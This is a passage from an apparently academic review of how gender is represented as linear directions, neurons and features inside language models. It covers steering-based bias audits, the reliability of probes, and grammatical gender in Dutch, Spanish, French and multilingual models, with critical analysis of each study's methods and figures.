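In the other task, the model had to say what a named person does for a living in a particular industry. Feminine names had positive projections and masculine names had negative ones. The edit narrowed the gap between feminine and masculine names for most of the job titles where it had been largest, a group that included "software engineer" and "nurse". The published version of the paper, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, reports that the method also works for racial bias.

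### Auditing credit decisions

Auditors usually test for gender bias by changing "male" to "female" in a prompt and comparing the answers. A model may pass this test and still react to less obvious signs of gender. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) leave gender out of the prompt and vary it inside the model. They first move each embedding to a neutral point on the gender vector, then add the vector multiplied by a number from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), in steps of 0.2. They scale the vector so that this range matches the range of disparity scores in their validation prompts. They then fit a straight line to the 11 results to measure the model's sensitivity to gender.

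They used this method on simulated credit, university admission, medical and court decisions, though the court task concerned race. In the credit task, each model read 1,000 profiles from a German dataset and judged whether the applicant was a good or bad risk. These are the effects on the probability of "bad", in percentage points, where a negative number means that the model treats women more favourably:

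| Model | Steering | Gender stated in prompt | Most strongly gendered names | Wider range of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.66 | +1.10 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

Stating the applicant's gender made little difference in Llama, but steering had a large effect. In Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, the two tests showed effects in opposite directions. To find out which test was right, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with first names from American birth records. With names given almost exclusively to one sex, both models favoured women, as steering had indicated, so a realistic application could trigger a bias that the stated-gender test had missed.

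The results with names are less conclusive about the size of the bias. Adding names that are only slightly less one-sided cut Llama's figure from −4.26 to −1.26. Such names still make a person's gender fairly clear, so the strongest names may also have differed in something else, such as age or ethnicity. The researchers also measured how much of the variation in a model's answers came from each item in the profile, such as credit history. Consistent with this explanation, adding names changed these shares by up to 0.07, compared with at most 0.02 for stating gender and 0.01 for steering.

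The steering figures also depend on the vector's scale. If the sensitivity is the slope of the line, it gives the change per unit, and moving from −1 to 1 would change Llama's answer by about 10 points. The other columns compare women with men directly, so the sizes are not strictly comparable. A gender vector from a second dataset gave −4.82 in Llama, close to the original −5.11, but only −0.93 in Ministral, where the original gave −2.36. The two vectors gave results with the same sign in all four models.

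The study does not report results for a random vector of the same length, which would show how much of the effect is specific to gender. The admission and medical tasks partly make up for the missing comparison. Most models showed differences of less than one percentage point on them, so adding a gender vector does not change every decision.

### Does good separation predict successful steering?

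If a linear classifier's accuracy at a layer predicted how well steering works there, researchers could choose a layer by running the classifier and skip the steering tests. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, compared classifier accuracy with steering results in Mistral 7B. They made pairs of prompts from multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, with one prompt in each pair ending in a more stereotypical answer than the other. They used the first principal component of the differences between the paired prompts' activations as the steering vector. At each layer, they measured how well a linear classifier separated the two kinds of prompt and how often the steered model answered correctly.

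Separation and the steered model's accuracy both rose sharply at around layer 13. However, the paper shows separation only for age, appearance and nationality, and accuracy at each layer only for age. It reports the same pattern for the other vectors, including gender, without showing the results. It gives only final scores for gender, where steering raised accuracy from 53.0% to 67.0% on new questions from the same set. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by an average of 3.9 points.

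The gender vector in this study also differs from the ones described so far in that it points from more to less stereotypical answers about gender, not from male to female. Its success shows that a model can be made to stereotype less, but provides little evidence about whether a female/male direction works best at the layer where it separates words best.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of prompts about a model's behaviour and personality. None was specifically about gender, but the steering vector was again a mean difference, here between answers that did and did not show the behaviour. Braun added it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B and measured the change in the log odds of the two answers. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the prompts overall, and for 3% to 50% of the prompts in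 individual sets.

Steering worked better for behaviours whose two groups of embeddings were further apart along the mean-difference direction, relative to their spread. It also worked better when the individual difference vectors pointed in similar directions. Explained variance measures something close to this similarity, so a gender direction may be more likely to steer well if the first component explains a large share of the variance.

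Separation along the discriminant direction was a less reliable guide. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the two groups were often completely separate along this direction but overlapped along the mean-difference direction. Across the 36 sets, separation along one was not significantly correlated with separation along the other. The evidence that separation predicts reliable steering is much stronger for the direction that the researcher adds, although Braun concludes that it holds for any direction. A probe can reach perfect accuracy by cancelling noise, even when the mean difference poorly describes how each individual embedding should change.

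Results from the eight models in the 2025 gender study also suggest that good separation does not guarantee an effective edit. The best layers had errors close to zero, so the sign of the projection almost always matched the model's answer. Yet subtracting the projection onto the weighted vector removed from 41% of the bias score in OLMo to 97% in Mistral-Nemo. Cyberey and colleagues call the correlation between projections and disparity scores a good indicator of how well the edit works. In their table, however, this indicator has a correlation of only about 0.14 with the share of bias removed by the weighted vector, and about 0.47 with the absolute reduction. Eight models are too few to establish either relationship.

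### Why gender neurons appear in earlier layers

A direction usually combines many coordinates, but some researchers look for gender in single neurons. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) searches for such neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each feed-forward neuron computes one number for every token, and the layer multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the token's embedding. Each neuron therefore has its own direction, but it adds to the embedding only at its own layer.

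You and colleagues ran feminine, masculine and gender-neutral sentences through the models and compared each neuron's activity on one category with its activity on the other two. They selected neurons that were on average more active, and more often active, for a single category. Most were in the first six layers in three of the four comparisons below, or nearly so:

| Model and sentences | Layers 0–5 | Layers 6–15 | Layers 16–25 | Layers 26 and above |
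|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, InclusiveGender | 47.3% | 23.1% | 16.8% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1, GCGender | 41.1% | 5.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, InclusiveGender | 78.4% | 8.7% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, GCGender | 90.8% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.3% |

If the neurons were spread evenly across layers, the first six layers would contain about 19% of them in Llama and 21% in Qwen. The neurons are clearly concentrated in these early layers, although for Llama on GCGender the last six layers contain just as many.

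To test whether the neurons affect the output, the researchers had the models rewrite sentences in a target gender with the neurons for the other two categories switched off. On InclusiveGender, this raised the share of feminine words in feminine rewrites by 0.17 percentage points in Qwen and 0.89 in Llama. For 20-word sentences, that is one extra feminine word in about every 29 sentences for Qwen and every six for Llama. The changes were small but mostly in the intended direction. Two human judges also found that more rewrites had the target gender, with increases from 85.4% to 99.0% and from 86.9% to 94.4%. The method often failed to increase the share of neutral words in neutral rewrites.

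The early position of these neurons seems to conflict with the steering vector for Llama 3.1, which Cyberey and colleagues took from layer 25. Both studies used the same model and overlapping sentences, since GCGender builds on the ChatGPT sentences in the steering study. To find the neurons, however, You and colleagues pooled activity over all the tokens in a sentence, including words like "she" and "waitress", whose gender neurons can detect in the early layers. Cyberey and colleagues used only the last token of the prompt, which carries no gender information until attention brings it from earlier words.

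Neurons' contributions to a gender direction also accumulate across layers. Because layers add to their input instead of replacing it, a gender signal from layer 2 can still be present at layer 25, along with later additions. Projecting an embedding onto the direction measures this accumulated signal, while counting neurons shows where the model adds to it. Later layers may also spread gender over many neurons that each respond to it weakly. A direction can combine these small contributions, but a search for neurons that strongly prefer one category will miss them.

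The layer pattern also depends on how the neurons are selected. An older method, which selects neurons whose chance of being active differs most between categories, put 41.9% of Qwen's gender neurons for GCGender in layers 16 to 25, where You and colleagues found only 1.9%. They argue that their neurons are the better set because switching them off has fewer unwanted effects. That supports using their neurons to control pronouns and job titles, but the number of neurons in a layer does not measure how strongly that layer affects the output. Steering along a direction and switching off neurons at the same layers, on the same task, would allow a direct comparison.

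## Gender directions in Dutch, Spanish and French models

Most of the evidence so far comes from English, which has little or no grammatical gender. Spanish and French assign it to every noun, and Dutch has separate forms of many profession words for women. In these languages, a direction that separates gendered words could reflect a person's gender, a word ending, a noun class or a stereotype. Researchers can sometimes vary one of these while holding the others fixed, which helps them find out whether the direction captures one of them or several.

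### Tracking gender while a model trains

Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, developed the method that a later study applied to Dutch. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia for 40 epochs (passes through the text), saving checkpoints (copies of the model) during training. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier on the static input embeddings of 82 gendered pairs, such as son/daughter, keeping a fifth of the data for testing. Accuracy was around 85% at the end of the first epoch and 93% after three.

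A single coordinate of the embedding, called the gender unit, became almost as informative as the whole vector. A classifier that used only this coordinate started at chance level and reached about 90% accuracy after four epochs. The unit mainly set female words apart from all others, while the remaining coordinates mainly set male words apart.

This asymmetry is a reason to doubt that one female/male direction fully describes gender. If neutral words form a third group, the difference between female and neutral words need not be the exact reverse of the difference between male and neutral words, so the two differences can span a plane.

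Van der Wal and colleagues also removed gender from the input embeddings with INLP, which deletes the directions that successive classifiers use to detect it. They measured the effect by comparing the model's final vectors for sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" with those for the same sentence about a man or a woman. On the fully trained model, three rounds of INLP greatly reduced the bias on this test and hardly affected the model's ability to predict words. The same treatment worked less well on the model from the end of the first epoch, when gender was less concentrated in one coordinate.

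The first round made the input embeddings of stereotypically female occupations much less female but those of stereotypically male occupations slightly more male, as one would expect if it mostly deletes the gender unit. In the sentence test, however, the first round reduced male bias more than female bias, and van der Wal and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal.

### A Dutch BERT trained from scratch

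In May 2026, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove extended the method to a transformer in *Is She Even Relevant?*. They trained a BERT model for 100 epochs on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words in total, of which they held back a fifth. At each checkpoint, they found a gender direction as follows:

1. Collect up to 200 occurrences of each gendered word and take its final-layer vector in each. If the model splits a word into pieces, average their vectors.
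2. Train a linear support vector machine to separate female from male vectors, and test it on words it has not seen. Repeat this five times with different test words.
3. Use the classifier's weight vector as the gender direction.

The paper describes a list of 60 word pairs, but its table of word counts contains 31 pairs, or 62 words. The researchers left out "zij", which means both "she" and "they", and "haar", which means both "her" and "hair".

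Accuracy began at the chance level of 50%, passed 68% by the end of the second epoch and levelled off just above 92% around epoch 20. The model's prediction error on held-out text also fell suddenly between epochs 16 and 20, so gender may have become easier to detect only because the model had become better at Dutch. Tracking another property, such as singular versus plural, in the same way would show whether the model learns gender at a different time.

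Klein and colleagues note that the LSTM reached its maximum much earlier, at epoch 3. But three epochs of the LSTM's training text contain about 270 million words, and 20 epochs of the Dutch text contain about 420 million, so the gap is smaller than it looks when counted in epochs.

The classifier never trains on its test words, but some of them contain words it may have trained on. Fourteen of the 62 are compounds of the Dutch words for father, mother, son and daughter, such as "schoonmoeder" (mother-in-law). A classifier trained on "moeder" may classify "schoonmoeder" correctly from its second half, especially if the model splits the compound into pieces. Keeping related words on the same side of the train-test split would make the test stricter.

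### How one direction can involve many coordinates

The Dutch model has no equivalent of the LSTM's gender unit. The best single coordinate, number 211, sorted words by gender with about 77% accuracy. When the researchers removed it and trained a new classifier on the other 767 coordinates, accuracy stayed above 92%. They conclude that the model distributes gender over many dimensions, and connect this with the claim in *Null It Out* that gender occupies many directions.

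These are different claims. A coordinate is one of the 768 numbers in a vector, whereas a direction can combine all 768. Suppose that the average female word has the value 0.14 on each of 100 coordinates, the average male word has −0.14, and words scatter around these averages independently with a standard deviation of 1. These are the accuracies of the best linear classifier:

| What the classifier can use | Accuracy |
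|---|---|
| One coordinate | 56% |
| All 100 coordinates | 92% |
| Any 99 coordinates | 92% |
| The direction with equal weight on all 100 | 92% |
| Everything except that direction | 50% |

No single coordinate matters much, yet all the gender information lies along one direction. Rotating the axes so that one points along this direction would create a "gender unit" without changing the distances or angles between words. The Dutch result therefore shows that the gender direction does not line up with any one coordinate, but it does not show how many gender directions there are.

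The experiment suggests that the coordinates carry overlapping information. If their scatter were independent, losing a coordinate that is 77% accurate on its own would lower the total accuracy from 92% to about 88%. The loss made almost no difference, so other coordinates must largely make up for it. The contrast with the LSTM involves the type of embedding as well as the type of network, because van der Wal and colleagues studied static input embeddings and Klein and colleagues studied contextual embeddings from the last layer.

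Klein and colleagues also looked for the asymmetry between female and male words. They trained a separate classifier on each coordinate and measured the share of each gender's words that it labelled correctly (its recall). Recall for male words was high on many coordinates, while recall for female words varied widely and was below 10% on several. They interpret this to mean that male information is spread out and female information is concentrated.

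A simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that the classes are unequal in size. A classifier that learns nothing useful from a coordinate tends to give every word the label of the larger class. The Dutch data contain 5,170 male vectors and 4,798 female ones, so an uninformative coordinate would produce high recall for male words and low recall for female words. Repeating the analysis with equal classes would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

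### What happens to "plumber" after "she"

The researchers then used the direction to test whether context can change how the model represents a profession. They wrote 5,148 short sentences, such as the Dutch for "She is a plumber" and "The man is a nurse", and projected the profession's final-layer vector from each sentence onto the direction. Some sentences used nouns such as "the mother" instead of pronouns, so the ambiguity of "zij" cannot explain the overall results.

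Many Dutch words for professions have an unmarked form, which was historically male but now refers to anyone, and a form with a female ending. For example, "verpleger" means a nurse of any gender, while "verpleegster" means a female nurse. The study labelled a profession as stereotypically female if women held more than half of its jobs in Dutch labour statistics, and as stereotypically male otherwise.

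Klein and colleagues counted a projection as correct if its sign matched the subject's gender. Accuracy was 82.5% when the subject fitted the stereotype and 43.7% when it did not. Converting their detailed figures into the share of professions that projected to the male side makes the pattern clearer:

| Profession | Male subject | Female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly men, unmarked form | 93% | 91% |
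| Mostly women, unmarked form | 40% | 40% |
| Mostly men, female ending | – | 17% |
| Mostly women, female ending | – | 3% |

Changing the subject of a sentence from a man to a woman hardly affected whether a profession projected onto the male or female side of the gender direction. Stereotypes and word endings had much larger effects. In sentences about women, professions done mostly by men projected onto the male side 91% of the time, but only 17% of the time when they had a feminine ending.

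The paper's description of unmarked forms as defaulting to male fits only the professions done mostly by men. In the other professions, unmarked forms projected to the female side 60% of the time, even when the subject was a man. The paper also reports that breaking the stereotype lowers accuracy by 53 points for male subjects and 32 for female subjects. The drops differ because the results include female endings, which occur only with female subjects and nearly always project female. With unmarked forms alone, the drops are 53 points for male subjects and 51 for female subjects.

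The model may still take the subject into account. Klein and colleagues left out the constant that sets the classifier's boundary when they projected the professions. A layer's vectors share an offset, so zero may be far from the true boundary, and moving the boundary would change every percentage in the table. A female subject could also shift all the professions towards the female side without moving many of them across zero. Measuring the average shift, as An and colleagues did for names followed by occupations, would detect this.

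The subject's gender may also lie along a different direction in the profession vectors from the one the classifier learned, which came from words such as "father" and "princess" whose gender is part of their meaning. In ELMo, a classifier trained for the purpose could usually recover a pronoun's gender from the vector of an occupation word. Training a similar classifier on the Dutch professions, with the subject's gender as the label, would show whether the information is missing or lies along another direction. It could well be missing, because 26 million words is a small training set for BERT.

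### Telling noun class from the gender of people

Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their gender direction may mix the effects of word endings and stereotypes. One remedy they propose is to invent professions that carry no stereotype, such as "blorateur" and "bloratrice", to isolate the effect of the endings. Spanish and French systematically mark nouns for objects as masculine or feminine, so researchers can also study grammatical gender in words unrelated to women or men. Dutch does not, so its ordinary nouns are little help in separating the two effects.

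Grammatical gender has a large effect on static embeddings. McCurdy and Serbetci (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, used the Word Embedding Association Test to compare English, Dutch, German and Spanish. The association of men with careers and women with family was statistically reliable only in English and Dutch. In Spanish, this association scored 0.13, while the association between a noun's grammatical gender and words for men or women scored 2.38.

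They then trained new embeddings on text in which every word had been reduced to its dictionary form, which removes most agreement endings. The grammatical association fell below 0.2 in every language. Most of the original association therefore seems to come from the articles and adjectives that agree with a noun.

*Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, by Zhou, Shi and colleagues, separates the two kinds of gender in static Spanish and French embeddings:

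1. Find a semantic gender direction by running PCA on pairs such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man).
2. Find a grammatical gender direction by applying discriminant analysis to about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns.
3. Subtract the semantic direction's projection onto the grammatical one, so that what remains is at right angles to it.

The grammatical direction predicted noun class with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French. Its cosine similarity to the original semantic direction was 0.389 (an angle of 67°). The two directions clearly differ but overlap, partly because the noun lists included words for people, such as "woman", that are both grammatically and semantically feminine.

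In Spanish, most of the inanimate nouns that Zhou and colleagues plotted lay near zero on the corrected semantic direction. The female and male forms of occupations lay on opposite sides, but the female forms were further from zero. Zhou and colleagues expect a word for a female nurse to be on the female side, so they treat only the unequal distances as bias. Their correction for occupations makes the distances equal and keeps the two forms on opposite sides.

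### Removing grammatical gender from contextual embeddings

In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (June 2026), Xiao and Li tried to separate the two kinds of gender. They used 5,988 Spanish and 5,998 French nouns, half masculine and half feminine. All the nouns name inanimate things, which avoids one source of overlap in the earlier study. Each noun appeared in ten neutral template sentences and in sentences from Wikipedia.

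The researchers took final-layer vectors from multilingual BERT and XLM-R for both languages, and from BETO for Spanish and CamemBERT for French. They estimated the grammatical gender direction in three ways: as the mean difference between masculine and feminine nouns, as the weights of a support vector machine, and by discriminant analysis.

A good grammatical direction should make masculine and feminine nouns alike when removed, but leave the contrast between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" (actress). Xiao and Li measured both effects on nouns they had not used to find the direction and on 100 occupation pairs per language:

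noun score = 1 − (gap after removal) / (gap before removal)

occupation score = (gap after removal) / (gap before removal)

The best value of each score is 1. Their combined score is the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

The paper describes two conflicting ways of measuring the gap. The first uses the direction that has just been removed. Every projection onto that direction is zero, so the noun score would always be 1 and the occupation score always 0. The published scores must therefore come from the second, which uses a semantic direction based on words for men and women.

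The two aims need not conflict. For example, suppose that the first axis is grammatical gender, the semantic direction is (0.39, 0.92), and masculine and feminine nouns differ by (1, 0). The nouns' gap along the semantic direction is 0.39. If the two forms of an occupation differ by (1, 2), their gap is 0.39 + 1.84 = 2.23. Deleting the first axis reduces the noun gap to zero and the occupation gap to 1.84, so the noun score is 1 and the occupation score is 0.83. The lost 17% of the occupation gap came from grammatical gender.

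These are the average results across languages, models and types of context:

| Direction | Noun score | Occupation score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

Discriminant analysis, the method used in the earlier study, did worst overall despite its high occupation score. A high occupation score is easy to get, because a method that removed nothing would score 1.

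### Why the mean difference did best

Xiao and Li suggest that averaging over thousands of nouns cancels noise, while the classifiers are sensitive to unusual contexts. This probably helps, but their scoring method gives the mean difference a more basic advantage. If the gap is the distance between the masculine and feminine averages along the semantic direction, deleting the exact mean difference reduces it to zero for any semantic direction. With new nouns, only a small sampling error remains. Deleting a classifier's direction leaves part of the mean difference in place, as it does when researchers try to hide gender from a linear classifier.

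The result therefore confirms that the mean difference is the right direction to remove, but it would have been much the same however the models represent gender. It does not support the study's further conclusion that grammatical gender is better described as a shift between two groups than as something a linear boundary can separate. Two groups can differ by a shift and also be linearly separable, and the study does not report how accurately each direction sorts nouns by gender.

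Some objects have cultural associations with women or men, such as the feminine "luna" (moon) and the masculine "sol" (sun) in Spanish. Xiao and Li gave such nouns less weight when computing the averages, hoping for a purer grammatical direction. With BETO and template sentences, this instead lowered the noun score from 0.980 to about 0.92. The same reasoning explains the drop. The noun score seems to measure the difference between the ordinary averages, so removing a weighted difference leaves a larger gap.

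Xiao and Li also conclude that unweighted template sentences give the best direction. Their figures for the unweighted mean difference support this only in part:

| Model | Noun score, templates | Noun score, Wikipedia | Combined score, templates | Combined score, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BETO, Spanish | 0.980 | 0.966 | 0.949 | 0.939 |
| Multilingual BERT, Spanish | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.870 | 0.884 |
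| XLM-R, Spanish | 0.957 | 0.948 | 0.888 | 0.901 |
| CamemBERT, French | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.875 | 0.837 |
| Multilingual BERT, French | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.855 | 0.836 |
| XLM-R, French | 0.980 | 0.964 | 0.855 | 0.860 |

Templates give a slightly higher noun score in all six cases, but Wikipedia sentences give a higher combined score in three of them. When the weighted versions are included, unweighted templates rank first in only two cases. With this many nouns, the choice of sentences seems to matter much less than the choice between a mean difference and a classifier.

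The occupation scores are better evidence of whether the models represent gender as a single thing. After the researchers removed the grammatical gender direction using unweighted templates, 76% to 92% of the contrast between female and male occupation forms remained. In these models, the difference between "actor" and "actriz" must therefore include much more than the difference between masculine and feminine nouns for objects. A single direction fitted to words for both people and objects would blend these two differences.

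### Whether languages share a gender direction

Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, tested whether multilingual BERT represents a person's gender in the same way across languages or separately in each. They used short biographies in English, French and Spanish, and averaged the final-layer vectors of all the tokens in each biography. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the person's gender in one language and applied it to another. They also ran 100 rounds of INLP in one language and tested whether this hid gender in the others.

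| Accuracy for gender | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "male" | 71.5% | 72.6% |
| Classifier trained on the same language | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| Classifier trained on English | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| After INLP in the same language | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| After INLP in English | 95.1% | 82.8% |

A gender classifier trained on English worked almost as well on French and Spanish as one trained on the language itself. But removing 100 English gender directions barely affected the accuracy of a new classifier trained on French or Spanish. Similarly, after INLP removed French gender directions, a classifier could still predict gender in English with 97.6% accuracy.

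To explain this, Gonen and colleagues compared the directions that INLP found in each language. The first English and first French directions had a cosine similarity of 0.777, the second pair 0.597 and the third 0.453. Over all pairs of the 100 English and 100 French directions, the average absolute similarity was 0.037, close to the value expected by chance. They conclude that languages share a few dominant gender directions and that each also has many of its own.

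A simpler arrangement could produce much the same pattern. Suppose each language has just one gender direction, the English and French directions have a cosine similarity of 0.777, and the vectors scatter equally in every direction. If the average French vector for each gender is two standard deviations from the boundary, a French classifier is 98% accurate, and the English direction sorts French biographies with 94% accuracy. Deleting the English direction removes only the part of the French gender difference that lies along it, so a new classifier can use the rest to reach 90% accuracy.

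The long list of language-specific directions may be largely a product of INLP, which often deletes more directions than hiding gender requires. The theorem behind LEACE implies that deleting three directions, one per language, would be enough to hide gender from linear classifiers within each language. Each direction is the difference between that language's mean embeddings for the two genders. Measuring the angles between these three differences would test more directly how much the languages share.

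Some of the difference between English and French may also come from grammar. Adjectives and profession words in French biographies have feminine or masculine forms with no English equivalent, and a classifier trained on French can use them. These forms nearly always match the person's gender, so the effects of the two can't be separated using the biographies.

### A shared feature in larger models

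In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found more evidence of sharing in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each embedding as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. For each language and grammatical property, they trained a linear probe on the middle layer and identified the 32 features that most influenced its prediction.

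One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. When the researchers deleted the features that mattered in the most languages, the probes' average accuracy for grammatical properties in Llama fell to 64%. Deleting four times as many features, including those shared by only two languages, lowered it slightly further, to 61%.

This is consistent with the failure of INLP to transfer, because Gonen and colleagues chose directions using one language and tested them on another, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues chose features that mattered in many languages. Brinkmann and colleagues also kept the original probes instead of training new ones, which might have found gender elsewhere. The accuracy figures are averages over several properties, including number and tense, so the drop for gender alone could be larger or smaller.

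Some of these features also represent grammatical number. The features for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6%, compared with an average of 13.9% for all pairs of grammatical values. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many languages express gender and number together, as in the French pronoun "il", which is both masculine and singular.

### What the last layer can't show

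The 2026 study of Dutch and the 2026 study of Spanish and French both used only final-layer embeddings. They therefore do not show how a gender direction changes from layer to layer, and the final layer may not be the best place to look for one.

Schröter and Basirat (2025), in *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, examined every layer of multilingual BERT in seven languages. They measured usable information, which is how much a noun's embedding reduces a linear classifier's uncertainty about the noun's grammatical gender. Usable information generally rose from the input stage to a peak between layers 9 and 11, then fell slightly at layer 12. Even in Italian, where a noun's ending usually reveals its gender, the average rose from 0.82 in the lower layers to 0.88 in the upper ones.

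Gender information transferred best between languages with the same gender categories. Arabic and Italian both divide nouns into masculine and feminine, and a classifier trained on Arabic worked well on Italian, although they belong to different families. Danish divides nouns into common and neuter, and a classifier trained on it worked poorly on the other languages. This suggests that Xiao and Li's results may depend partly on Spanish and French having the same two classes, as they acknowledge.

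Schröter and Basirat interpret the larger amount of gender information in the upper layers as evidence that meaning contributes more to grammatical gender than word form does. But the nouns came from complete sentences, so the upper-layer embeddings may instead contain more gender information from neighbouring articles and adjectives.

The layers missing from the Dutch study matter most in the profession test. BERT's last layer feeds directly into its prediction of the word at each position, so the last-layer vector for "plumber" may reflect the word itself more than the person it describes. The effect of "she" on this vector could be stronger a few layers earlier.
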